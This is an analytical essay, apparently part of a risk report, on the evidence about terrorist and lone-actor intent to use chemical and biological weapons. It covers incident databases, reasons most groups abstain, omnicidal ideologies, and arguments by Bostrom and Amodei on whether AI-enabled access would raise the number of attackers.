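| By individuals | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| With biological agents | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| By individuals with biological agents | 48 | 10 | 21% |

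The total for "successful" attacks is close to the number of attacks and attempted attacks in Binder's edition. That edition counts an event as a "success" if it got as far as an attempted attack, even if it harmed nobody.

Individuals succeeded about half as often as everyone else (26% against 48%). Part of the reason is that 59% of their attempts involved a biological agent, compared with 16% of everyone else's, and attempts with biological agents rarely succeeded for either group (21% for individuals, 20% for everyone else). With other weapons, individuals succeeded 32% of the time and everyone else 54%. Part of that gap may be an artifact of the data, because "everyone else" includes unidentified attackers, who mostly come to notice by attacking. Of the 60 events for which Binder lists the ideology as unknown, 45 were attacks.

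START's "individual" means one person, while its "small autonomous cell" has two to nine members, so Righetti's lone actors could fall into either category.

In *An Army of One*, Ackerman and Pinson (2014) used the same research programme's data to study individuals and autonomous cells. Compared with larger organisations, these actors were motivated less by religious and ethnic causes and more by narrow or purely personal concerns. They also tended to fit their ambitions to their abilities. Pinson told a meeting described in START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* that such people "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares". This is reassuring about the people in the data, but less informative about those who wanted something far beyond their abilities and so never started.

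The rule about ideology also excludes some of the most dangerous individuals. In a companion database of people who pursued or used these weapons, Binder found 12 individuals whose plots each killed five or more people, 203 in total. All 12 were ordinary criminals, and only one was known to have an advanced education. A trial database of purely criminal events lists 71, mostly from 2014 to 2023, that caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Some of these offenders attacked the public to hurt an employer or a business rival, and some of the events with the most casualties resulted from ignorance or indifference. A threat model limited to terrorists would miss these offenders, although few of them seem to have intended mass casualties.

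### What is missing

A plot that somebody drops without telling anyone leaves no trace. Binder knows of only 32 plots that their plotters abandoned, about 5% of all events. If Righetti's estimates of persistence are even roughly right, abandonment should be by far the most common ending, and most abandoned plots must be missing from the count. Of the 32 known cases, 12 led to a plot with conventional weapons. Binder suggests that many successful conventional attackers may also have looked into a CBRN weapon first, though nobody has demonstrated this.

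The figures for different movements support the same conclusion. All 22 events that Binder attributes to anti-abortion activists were attacks. They probably dropped other plans that nobody heard about. Only 2 of the 22 events attributed to right-wing extremists were attacks. They may be less competent, or the police may have watched them more closely.

Binder also links swings in the number of failed plots to periods of stronger enforcement. That number rose and fell a year or two after the Islamic State's attacks did. The United States accounts for 21% of the events and 35% of the identified individuals, which Binder attributes mainly to the openness of American courts. If other countries published as much, their totals would probably rise. Some attacks may also be mistaken for accidents or natural outbreaks, as the Rajneeshees' salmonella attack was for about a year.

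Large attacks are much harder to miss than small ones. Ackerman and Pinson cite research that found newspapers report violent events above a certain size without selection bias. The missing cases are therefore probably small attacks and failed plots. The recorded death toll should be more complete than the count of attempts.

Other errors inflate the count. A conversation about a poison can enter the database as a plot. So can a police claim that later turns out to be false, such as the one about ricin in London, unless someone corrects the entry. Coders also record the agent a plotter intended to use even if the plotter obtained a different one, so a fantasy about a nerve agent can look like a nerve agent programme. One organisation may also account for dozens of events, which makes the number of separate decisions to seek a weapon much smaller than 593.

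Stricter standards of evidence also distort the picture, because they leave fewer attempts to count and make the remaining plotters seem more competent. Carus's catalogue has only 14 cases in the twentieth century in which terrorists took an interest in biological agents, and in 8 of them the terrorists acquired one. That looks like a success rate of 57%, nearly three times the 20% in Righetti's table. "Acquired" and "successful" don't mean quite the same thing, but a bigger reason for the gap is probably that plots that got far leave better evidence than plots that didn't.

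### The ricin comparison

Estimates of how many attempts stay hidden are mostly guesswork, and ricin gives some idea of how widely they vary. Righetti compares about 0.3 publicly known ricin incidents a year in the United States with some experts' belief that the true rate of intent is above 10 a year. If those experts are right, the public hears of fewer than one case in thirty.

Different definitions may explain some of that gap. About 20 of the events in Binder's criminal database involved ricin, and 62% of all its events took place in the United States. If the same share of ricin cases were American, criminals alone would account for a little over one American case a year. If the figure of 0.3 leaves criminals out, adding these cases would make the gap much smaller, but the total would still be far below 10.

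The rest depends on what the experts mean by intent, because far more people will have looked up how to make ricin than have committed money and time to it. Police and intelligence agencies may know of cases that never reached court, in which case the experts could be right, but outsiders can't check a belief based on secret files.

Even a correct figure for the hidden share of ricin plots wouldn't transfer easily to other weapons. Ricin appeals to people who want to poison one person, and making it is much easier to attempt than building a virus. The hidden share of virus plots could be larger, because beginners might give up before doing anything a neighbour or supplier would notice. It could also be smaller, because a serious project takes longer and requires unusual purchases.

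### Inferring intent from the counts

The databases are most reliable as a minimum count. They show that people with a cause have repeatedly done more than talk about these weapons, that most of them chose chemicals, and that individuals have been more drawn to biological agents than organisations have. They don't set an upper limit on how many people considered such a weapon, and the experts' figure for ricin shows how much disagreement that allows.

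Attack counts are also a poor measure of how much harm attackers wanted to do, since sarin released on a crowded train and a mustard shell fired at soldiers each count as one chemical attack. Binder could not establish the education of 393 of the 541 people in the database of individuals, which makes it difficult to tell whether capable people try more or less often than others.

The most serious problem is that these lists include only people who both wanted a weapon and had some hope of getting it. They leave out anyone who would like to start an epidemic but assumes they couldn't. The small number of biological attacks could therefore equally mean that hardly anyone wants to carry one out or that many more people do but the difficulty puts them off. In the second case, easier access would be far more dangerous.

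## Why do most violent groups avoid these weapons, and who are the exceptions?

In 1975 Brian Jenkins, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, considered whether terrorists would ever use nuclear weapons and concluded that they "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". None of the best-known groups of the day, such as the IRA in Northern Ireland, ETA in Spain and the Red Brigades in Italy, had killed large numbers of people, according to *Catastrophe Update*, an article on the journalist Judith Miller's website.

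In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, Jenkins (1976) argued that mass casualties don't serve terrorists' goals and could turn the population against them. He thought a nuclear explosion or a deliberate release of radioactive material the least likely threats, and minor incidents and hoaxes more plausible. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that he later extended the argument to mass killings with chemical or biological weapons.

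His forecast has held up well. No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon, attacks with radioactive material have been rare, and hoaxes have been common. But someone who believed that terrorists wanted these weapons and couldn't get them would have made the same forecast.

Almost twenty years after Jenkins's remark, Bruce Hoffman, another RAND analyst, challenged it. Hoffman and others who wrote about a "new terrorism" in the 1990s argued that religious groups had fewer reasons to limit their violence, because they saw killing as a duty and answered to God rather than to a public. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in 1995 seemed to prove them right. After 9/11 Jenkins revised his remark, accepting that many terrorists now wanted a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead. But Jenkins (2008), in *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?*, an article that accompanied his book of the same name, still saw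 a reason for restraint, arguing that a nuclear attack would endanger the people terrorists claim to fight for and rely on.

The "new terrorism" writers were right that some groups would kill thousands of people if they could, but they were less accurate about which weapons those groups would choose. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State killed far more people with aeroplanes, guns and explosives than with chemicals. Groups that have no objection to mass killing must have other reasons for avoiding these weapons.

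### Why most groups hold back

Most terrorists fight for a nation, a territory or a form of government, so they need people to survive. Torres (2016), a philosopher who studies who might try to destroy humanity, points out that the IRA could hardly have reclaimed Northern Ireland by destroying global society. This reasoning applies strongly to starting a pandemic but only weakly to releasing chlorine, which would have left most of Northern Ireland unharmed. For smaller attacks, a group is constrained more by its supporters. It depends on them for money, recruits and shelter, and some may object to poison even if they accept bombs.

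The Islamic State stayed silent about its chemical attacks, although it publicized almost everything else it did. That silence is some of the best evidence that violent groups find these weapons embarrassing, but there are other possible explanations, and the group still carried out the attacks. The 2003 fatwa permitting weapons of mass destruction is similarly ambiguous. If bin Laden asked for it, he presumably expected some of his followers to object to such weapons, but also expected a cleric to be able to persuade them.

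A contagious disease creates a more practical problem, because it may kill the group's own people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that even the Islamic State has constituents and would not want an attack to affect large numbers of them. An epidemic that began in London or New York could well reach Iraq and Syria, where hospitals would struggle more to treat it. This concern has limits, since al-Fahd's ruling did permit attacks that killed some Muslims, but accepting an epidemic at home would go much further than accepting some Muslim deaths in an attack on America.

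Conventional weapons also work well enough for most purposes. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS. They are cheap, reliable and frightening. Even the 9/11 hijackers combined two familiar methods, hijacking and suicide attack. The Sydney plotters turned to gas only after failing to get a bomb onto a plane, and some plotters in Binder's data abandoned CBRN plots for conventional ones. This suggests that many plotters will use whichever kind of weapon seems more likely to work.

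Trying something new is also risky for a group in hiding. A device that fails embarrasses the group and wastes money and time, while long experiments give the police more chances to notice. CSIS describes most terrorist groups as conservative for this reason. They tend to adopt technology that is already on sale or that armies have proved, as the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba did when it used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab in 2023. If the risk of failure deters groups, those best able to withstand failure should experiment most. That fits the history fairly well, because Aum, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State all had money and somewhere to work.

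The evidence that fear of retaliation holds groups back is weaker. Al-Qaeda's leaders expected an American attack on Afghanistan and carried out 9/11 regardless. Aum dismantled its facilities after arrests in 1990 but resumed work on biological weapons within two years. Deterrence probably works better on governments that might supply a group. Jenkins wanted American leaders to warn such states that they would be held responsible for what their clients did, and CSIS thinks that sponsors such as Iran prefer limited attacks that they can deny. Jenkins (2007), in *Nuclear Terror*, wrote that officials tended to reject the idea of deterring terrorists themselves because deterrence seemed to imply accepting nuclear weapons as permanent. Nobody can count the attacks that fear prevented, so retaliation might matter more than these cases suggest.

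### Lack of desire or lack of means?

All of these explanations assume that groups could have used CBRN weapons more often but chose not to. The incident counts are also consistent with groups wanting to use these weapons but being unable to. If that is the case, easier access could lead to many more attacks.

Most violent groups have had plenty of guns and explosives and could usually have killed more people with them than they did. This is good evidence that most groups lack mass-casualty intent, but it doesn't apply to the few that killed as many people as they could.

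Groups' own statements about their reasons are harder to interpret. When al-Qaeda's ruling council debated these weapons, some members objected that anything they could get would be too weak to matter. This seems to be an objection about capability, but it also implies that those members did not want a weak chemical or biological weapon for its own sake. Asahara blamed Aum's biological failures on an American trick. Leaders who have failed may well call a weapon useless to save face, and leaders with moral doubts may prefer to give their fighters a practical excuse. A private statement made before a programme has failed is therefore better evidence of a group's reasons than a public one made afterwards.

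The choice of agent is ambiguous too. Al-Qaeda worked on anthrax, the Islamic State on mustard agent and chlorine, and their supporters on ricin, none of which spreads from person to person. A group that wanted to protect its own side would choose such agents, but so would a group with limited skills, since chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical and building a virus is beyond nearly everyone. Aum's reported search for Ebola suggests that contagion did not put off every group.

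Failure has not ended interest in these weapons. Aum kept trying for years after its first failures. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. In the 2025 case in Gujarat, investigators said that the doctor and his two accomplices planned to poison water supplies, temple food and crowded markets, but that he had not yet managed to isolate any ricin. Failures by different people are weaker evidence of determination than Aum's persistence, because each new plotter may know little about the previous failures, or may have learned about ricin from news reports that made it sound easier than it is.

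Some kinds of evidence distinguish the two explanations better than others, because they predict different things.

| What to look for | If groups don't want the weapons | If groups can't get them | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group makes a usable weapon | It seldom uses it | It uses it as widely as it can | The Islamic State used mustard agent mainly against troops |
| Materials become easy to get | Little changes | Attacks increase | Al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out about 20 chlorine attacks while supplies were plentiful |
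| A programme fails | The group returns to ordinary weapons | It tries another unconventional weapon | Aum turned from biology to sarin |
| Leaders debate in private | They object on moral or political grounds | They complain of cost and difficulty | Al-Qaeda's council argued mostly about usefulness |

Neither explanation fits every case. The Islamic State is the best evidence of limited desire, because it had a chemical weapon, many potential victims and no scruples about killing them. Al-Qaeda in Iraq is better evidence of limited means. A reasonable interpretation is that groups weigh a weapon's usefulness against the difficulty of getting and using it, and that for most of them the benefit is small and the difficulty great. Reducing the difficulty would then change the minds of groups for which the decision was already close, and nobody knows how many such groups exist.

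Almost all of this evidence concerns chemicals. No non-state group has ever had a usable weapon based on a contagious pathogen, so nobody has observed a group deciding whether to use one. There is more reason to expect restraint with such a weapon than with chlorine, because it would put the group's own people at risk, but that expectation rests on reasoning rather than observed choices.

More internal records could reduce the uncertainty, especially minutes or letters written before a programme ran into trouble. Undercover operations might also help, because a suspect offered a fake weapon doesn't have to make or find one, so his choice depends only on whether he wants it. If suspects who accepted explosives regularly refused a supposed pathogen, that would be strong evidence of an aversion to this kind of weapon. However, the police choose whom to approach, so the results would describe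 suspects and not the wider population. A suspect may also accept a weapon he would never have looked for.

### Beliefs that favour mass death

The reasons for restraint are much weaker for someone who wants society or humanity to end. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) defines existential terrorism as violence by non-state actors that might cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. It identifies three kinds of belief that could motivate a group to attempt this deliberately: that the world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it, that nature would be better off without people, and that ending all human life would be worthwhile because it would end human suffering.

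In 2018, Torres had published two papers on the same question, sorting people who might destroy the world by identity and motive. One of the papers lists real people who had expressed a wish to kill everyone. Knutsson, a philosopher, objected that such a list misses anyone who kept quiet about the wish. It probably also includes people who never meant it, so it is a poor guide to how many people would act.

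Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, also sorted these actors by goal: killing a large share of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, or causing extinction. Different goals call for different weapons. Someone who wants a war needs an attack that provokes governments, and someone who hates industrial society might prefer to attack its machinery. A contagious pathogen has the clearest advantage for killing most or all of humanity. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that weapons based on biotechnology, mostly pathogens, are the only existing ones with which terrorists could plausibly threaten humanity on their own.

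Many people believe in a coming apocalypse, and most are content to wait for it. Kallenborn and Ackerman regard believers as dangerous only if they think they must bring it about themselves. The groups they cite behaved very differently. Aum attacked the public with nerve agents. The Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, an American white supremacist group, stockpiled cyanide in the 1980s to poison city water supplies, but the FBI raided its compound before it could do so. Thirty-nine members of Heaven's Gate, which expected salvation from extraterrestrials, killed themselves in 1997 and harmed nobody else. Two of these three groups chose chemical weapons, but Kallenborn and Ackerman picked well-known examples, so the proportion is weak evidence about apocalyptic groups in general. Many of Aum's attacks also had practical motives, so its choice of weapons did not follow directly from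 its doctrine.

Extreme environmentalists have been more explicit about disease. In 1989 an article in the *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would eliminate humans and no other species. It may have been meant partly to shock. The Gaia Liberation Front called humanity a virus and a cancer in its manifesto, and the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself if pressing a button would kill millions of people. There is no sign that he ever tried to do so. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, did kill people, but he used mail bombs and wanted to destroy industrial civilisation rather than the human species.

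Of these believers, the members of RISE came closest to a biological attack. Two college students in Chicago founded the group in the early 1970s. They wanted to kill off humanity with disease-causing microbes and repopulate the Earth with a small group of enlightened people. The plot collapsed in January 1972 after frightened recruits went to the authorities. Biological weapons suited the group's ideology because they would spare animals and leave the planet habitable. The case shows that some people wanted to wipe out humanity with disease long before modern biotechnology, though the founders had little prospect of carrying out the plan.

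The third belief comes from moral philosophy. Negative utilitarianism holds that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, and in its strongest form that only suffering counts. In 1958 R. N. Smart objected that the theory would approve of a "benevolent world-exploder" who kills everyone to prevent further suffering. Knutsson (2017) calls this the most common argument against negative utilitarianism, and notes that those who make it often hold other theories that judge actions by their results. Some of those theories have similar problems. Ordinary utilitarianism, for example, might approve of killing everyone if happier beings would take their place. Philosophers who accept a theory with this implication do not necessarily plan to act on it, and many would deny that the theory justifies killing anyone in practice.

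In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent actor who had explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in 2025 held a related view, that it is wrong to bring people into existence, and he used conventional explosives. Strong negative utilitarianism doesn't clearly favour using disease. A pandemic would cause enormous suffering, and it would not end human suffering if anybody survived. One that killed only humans would also leave animals to suffer.

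Nobody has a reliable count of how many people hold any of these beliefs, or of how many believers have become violent. The cases above suggest that few have, even allowing for plots that never came to light, and that those who do often use conventional weapons.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the 8 billion people alive want to exterminate humanity, but they take some comfort from how hard it would be to do alone. People join ordinary terrorist groups for many reasons, including family ties, romance and a search for excitement, but few of those reasons would persuade someone to help end the world. RISE's frightened recruits illustrate this. Aum is only a partial exception, because most of its 10,000 Japanese members had no part in its weapons work. But a leader can get help from followers who don't know what they're working towards, or who are too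 frightened to leave.

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI* (Stone, 2023) quotes Ackerman as saying in an interview that some people would definitely like to destroy humanity, but that he wouldn't lose sleep over it at the moment. This is a judgement about extinction, which is extremely hard to achieve. Someone who tried to kill everyone and killed 100,000 people would have failed by that standard, but would still have carried out by far the deadliest terrorist attack in history. The argument that attackers would need a group, and that recruits might be frightened off, would no longer apply if technology let one person do what now takes a team.

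### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would then each destroy at least one city. Some would act out of hatred or revenge, others because of delusions or as part of an extortion plot, and a few just to see what would happen.

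Bostrom argues that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to carry out such an attack, so a large enough population will contain some who do. If $N$ people are capable of an attack and a share $p$ of them would want to carry one out, the expected number of attackers is $Np$. The argument is valid, but it gives no value for $p$, because Bostrom presents his assumption as plausible and does not measure it.

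How much this matters depends on $N$. If all 8 billion people could destroy a city, a $p$ of only 1 in 80 million would produce 100 attackers. If only 100,000 people could do it, the same $p$ would give about a 1 in 800 chance of even one attacker. Both calculations use a $p$ worked backwards from Bostrom's "hundreds", not an estimate of real intent. His argument is persuasive when nearly everyone has the weapon, but it gives almost no reason to expect an attacker when only specialists do, which is much closer to the present situation.

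Bostrom also imagines a biological weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after a single release. He thinks civilisation would probably not survive more than a few years in such a world, and cites Aum and al-Qaeda as groups that would likely have used nuclear or biological weapons if they had obtained them. Aum is a reasonable example, but al-Qaeda is a poor one for a weapon that kills billions, because its leaders claimed to fight for Muslims and some of them wanted these weapons only as a deterrent. If groups like Aum appear once every few decades, the end of civilisation could come later than Bostrom suggests.

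Ćirković, an astronomer who replied to Bostrom, proposes using deradicalisation to shrink what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Counter-extremism programmes might reach people who belong to a movement or talk openly about its ideas. They are less likely to reach Bostrom's curious or deluded individuals, who may not belong to any movement.

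### People with nobody to answer to

The FBI recently began using the category "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who commit crimes mainly out of hatred for society and a wish to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos. CSIS considers nihilistic individuals and cults a bigger biological weapons threat than political groups, because many of them want mass casualties and have no constituents to protect.

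This is a sensible inference from the reasons for restraint, but there is little evidence that nihilists prefer these weapons. The category is new, and it describes a motive rather than a choice of weapon. In one case involving poison, US prosecutors in 2024 charged a leader of the Maniac Murder Cult, a neo-Nazi network that glorifies murder, with urging an undercover agent to hand out poisoned sweets to Jewish children in New York. Even this plan was aimed at chosen victims, and the poison would not have spread beyond them.

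Other lone actors also lack an organisation that might restrain them. In START's data, individuals' attempts involved biological agents far more often than everyone else's did, which is consistent with this lack of restraint making a difference. But many of the biological events involved toxins, which suit someone who wants to poison one person at least as well as someone who wants to kill thousands, so the figures don't show that individuals are more drawn to epidemics.

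Attackers who belong to no organisation may also have reasons to avoid these weapons. Many write manifestos to impress strangers online, and most have relatives whom an epidemic could kill. Those who want fame or revenge may find a gun more satisfying, because it lets them choose their victims and see the result at once. An epidemic would take weeks to develop, and the world might never learn who started it. An attacker who doesn't mind dying, wants no credit and doesn't care who is killed would have none of these reasons to hold back, and would also be unusually hard for the police to find in advance.

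## Do ability and motive go together, and would easier access create new intent?

Someone willing to start an epidemic would still need to know how, and so far very few people have known. Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) that this protection would not last. He argued that the twentieth century's worst weapons had required rare materials, secret information or large installations, while genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Engineered organisms could also copy themselves, so a single release might do far more damage than a single bomb.

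Joy had been thinking about Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends in a 17-year campaign. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy wrote. He did not suggest that biologists are less likely than mathematicians to become killers.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, quotes Joy and adds a claim of exactly that kind. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. He thinks ability and motive may be negatively correlated, meaning that the people best able to release a plague are less likely than others to want to. His argument has five steps:

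1. Mass destruction takes both the ability and the wish to cause it.
2. Only a small number of highly trained people have the ability.
3. Those people seldom have the wish, because they tend to have stable personalities, promising careers and a lot to lose.
4. Many other people do want to kill, but lack the skill and discipline.
5. AI could give them the skill of a trained virologist by guiding them through the work over weeks or months.

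Amodei concludes that if such people get an easy way to kill millions, sooner or later one of them will use it.

Hardly anyone disputes that an attack takes both ability and motive, or that few people could build a virus today. The 2025 laboratory trial could not settle how soon AI will give more people that ability. There is less evidence for the claims about motive than for those about capability. Amodei's description of a typical biologist is plausible, and he names a few famous exceptions, but he gives no data. He worries that the number of malicious people may be large but doesn't estimate it.

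An example with invented numbers shows why the correlation matters. Suppose that, of 10 million people, 100 would start an epidemic if they could and 100,000 have the skill.

| Willingness of skilled people | Able and willing today | Able and willing if AI made everyone able | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the average | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000-fold |
| Average | 1 | 100 | 100-fold |
| Ten times the average | 10 | 100 | 10-fold |

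Easier access raises the danger in every row of the table, so Joy's warning doesn't depend on Amodei's claim. But the claim does affect how reassuring the absence of deliberate epidemics so far should be. That absence is weak evidence about how everyone else would behave if skilled people are unusually peaceful, but if skilled people are unusually willing to attack, it suggests that few unskilled people would attack either.

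### Educated terrorists

Terrorists are often well educated, which looks like evidence against Amodei's view. The journalist and terrorism researcher Peter Bergen summarises two studies in CTC Sentinel (2026). In 2006 he and Swati Pandey examined the education of 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks, including 9/11 and the 2005 London bombings. All the masterminds had degrees. More than half of the 79 had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees, most often in engineering. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog later studied 335 terrorists, whom Bergen describes as ranging from jihadists to right-wing and left-wing extremists. Among those who had attended university, engineering was again by far the most popular subject.

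Amodei argues that if an attack is difficult, the people who succeed must be able, even if able people in general are less inclined to violence. This argument is a reasonable answer to Bergen and Pandey, who chose five attacks that had succeeded on a large scale, but a weaker one to Gambetta and Hertog, whose sample seems to have been much broader. It also doesn't fully explain the London bombings, since carrying a bomb onto a train doesn't require a university education. Organisations with plenty of volunteers may instead pick the educated ones, in which case the figures reflect the recruiters' preferences as well as the volunteers' motives.

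Both studies measure the share of terrorists who are educated, while Amodei's claim is about the share of educated people who become terrorists. To get from one to the other, we need to know how common education is in the population the terrorists came from. If half of a country's terrorists went to university but only a fifth of its people did, graduates were four times as likely as non-graduates to become terrorists. If half of its people also went, the two groups were equally likely to. Most of the jihadists in the 2006 study probably came from places where far fewer than half of young men went to university, so graduates were probably overrepresented.

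That counts against any general claim that educated or technically skilled people are less violent. It doesn't directly test the claim about specialists, because an engineering degree doesn't teach anyone to build a virus, and the five attacks used explosives and aeroplanes. But it weakens the reasoning behind that claim, because engineers also tend to have good careers, disciplined habits and a lot to lose, and some became terrorists anyway. Anyone who thinks these traits would keep virologists out of terrorism needs a reason to think virologists are different.

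### Specialists

The evidence on specialists themselves is mostly one case, that of Bruce Ivins, if the FBI was right about him. There are so few specialists that finding only one case does not support Amodei. Righetti puts the number of people with a PhD in laboratory biology at about 150,000. One attack among 150,000 people since 1990 is a rate of about one per 5 million people a year. At that rate, the world's 8 billion people would carry out around 1,500 biological attacks a year, whereas START's database lists 28 in more than three decades. A rate calculated from one case, which no court ever tested, could easily be ten times too high, but even then specialists would be heavily overrepresented.

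Ivins worked with anthrax every day, an opportunity that almost nobody else has, so his case doesn't show that biologists are more murderous than other people. Amodei's claim is about how many people want to cause mass death, which nobody has measured for biologists or anyone else.

Righetti's model has the opposite pattern to Amodei's. It gives biology PhDs an attempt rate ten times that of science graduates and thirty times that of everyone else. Righetti argues, partly from interviews with experts, that biologists are more likely to try because they are more aware that such weapons are possible and have a better chance of making one. Both writers could be right. Biologists may be less likely than other people to want an epidemic but more likely to attempt one, because the few who do want one know they might succeed.

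Amodei's exceptions are also weaker evidence than he suggests. He writes that Kaczynski, Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo did not use contagious agents because they lacked the ability to make or obtain them. That explains their choice only if they wanted to use such agents. Kaczynski mailed bombs to particular people, and an epidemic would not have served the motive that investigators proposed for Ivins. Aum is the best example because it reportedly searched for Ebola. Some of the experts Righetti consulted thought that both Aum and Kaczynski might have pursued a virus if modern biology had been within their reach, but this is a guess.

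### Would more people try if it were easier?

If biologists attempt these weapons more often because they expect to succeed, people who gain the same ability from AI might also attempt them more often. Righetti compares someone who expects a biological weapon to take a year, with a 1% chance of working, to someone who expects it to take three months, with a 20% chance. The shorter project offers 80 times as much chance of success per month of work, and it seems obvious that more people would start it. Righetti therefore doubles the attempt rate of people without a biology PhD in the scenario where AI helps them with both laboratory work and planning.

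A simple inequality makes the reasoning more precise. A person who weighs up the project will start it if

$$p \times V - c \times T > A$$

where $p$ is the chance of success they expect, $V$ is how much they value success, $T$ is the number of months they expect to spend, $c$ is the monthly cost in effort, money and risk, and $A$ is what they expect to get from the best alternative, such as a shooting. AI could raise $p$ and reduce $T$. Few attackers will calculate like this, and Amodei describes most lone attackers as disturbed and irrational, but the inequality does show where ease should matter and where it shouldn't.

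Easier access should matter only to people who already place a high value on the result. For nearly everyone $V$ is far below zero, and no improvement in $p$ or $T$ would tempt them. Americans commit between 5 and 8 homicides per 100,000 people a year, and Righetti points out that those who want to kill hundreds of thousands of strangers must be a much smaller group than ordinary murderers. Easier access would create new intent, in the sense of a settled aim, among people who already had the wish but had dismissed it as hopeless.

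A would-be attacker's beliefs about AI's usefulness also matter more than its actual usefulness. A beginner who overestimates a chatbot's help may start a project that a virologist would know to be hopeless, so AI could raise the number of attempts before it raises the number of successes. Conversely, an AI system may become able to help without would-be attackers realising it.

Simpler weapons make $A$ large. Bergen notes in CTC Sentinel that Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed about ten times as many people with guns as Ivins killed with anthrax. Vehicle attacks killed eight people in Manhattan in 2017 and 14 in New Orleans in 2025, and required little skill or preparation. Someone satisfied with a death toll like that has no reason to spend three months on a virus, even with a good chance of success. Only those who want thousands of deaths, or disease in particular,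 would prefer the virus.

Al-Qaeda's leaders behaved much as the inequality predicts. According to the Belfer Center, they took little interest in crude toxins and poisons, although these were easier to make than the weapons they did pursue. They seem to have left such attacks to individual cells and planners. The leaders weren't drawn to an easy weapon that didn't serve their aims, but some of the people below them were, perhaps because they had smaller ambitions or fewer options.

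Groups are also slow to change their methods. The 9/11 Commission reported that al-Qaeda was at first sceptical of the plan to use several aircraft on 9/11 because of its scale and complexity, though it eventually adopted the plan. Such caution makes an established group unlikely to be the first to attempt an AI-designed plot with a pathogen. That caution would offer much less protection once somebody else had shown that such a plot could work.

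### The objection Amodei takes most seriously

Amodei accepts that people may not use a weapon just because they can. He calls this the best objection to his argument and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. Biological weapons might infect the attacker, are hard to aim at particular people and don't suit the military fantasies many violent people have. Disturbed loners may also lack the patience for a project that takes several months, even with an AI system guiding every step.

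He replies that these protections are flimsy. Motives can change for any reason or none, ideological terrorists will work on a plot for a long time, and someone who wants to kill as many people as possible will be drawn to biology. Advances in biology might also allow attackers to target people of a particular ancestry, which would remove one reason for restraint. He adds that even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once".

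Amodei's example of patient terrorists, the 9/11 hijackers, supports his argument less than it seems to. They were patient, but an organisation also funded them, trained them and gave them orders. They belong to the educated group in Bergen and Pandey's study, so they are not much like the undisciplined loner who is supposed to gain a virologist's abilities from AI. To be dangerous in the way Amodei fears, a loner would need to be as persistent as the hijackers without an organisation's support, or have an AI system good enough to make persistence unnecessary.

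Amodei's point about a single occurrence, like Bostrom's argument, lacks a figure for how many people have the motive, so "sooner or later" could mean ten years or a thousand. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he expects a serious risk of a major attack across "millions of people and a few years of time". He thinks the possible death toll, in the millions or more, justifies acting without a better estimate.

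### Alarm and imitation

Hearing about a weapon can also change people's intent, even if the weapon is no easier to make. The most direct evidence is a letter dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, to Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's military commander. Al-Zawahiri wrote of chemical and biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy kept warning that such weapons were simple to make from materials that were easy to get.

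The letter came from a computer that the *Wall Street Journal* acquired after the fall of the Taliban. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* recounts that the reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul from a seller who claimed they came from Atef's office. Atef died in an American air strike in November 2001, so he could not confirm this. The *Journal* described the files in December 2001, and Cullison wrote about them again in *The Atlantic* in 2004. The remark can therefore be traced to the computers Cullison bought, but the evidence that they came from Atef's office is partly the word of someone selling stolen goods.

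Although the letter was private and predates the programme's failure, al-Zawahiri's account of his own group can't be entirely right. Bin Laden had probably been interested in unconventional weapons for about five years by then. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* dates the biological programme to about 1999, which fits the letter, but suggests other possible reasons for it. Al-Qaeda may have been frustrated with its stalled nuclear effort, or may have wanted biological weapons for what only they could do. The first commitment was also small, with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000 (Combating Terrorism Center, 2010).

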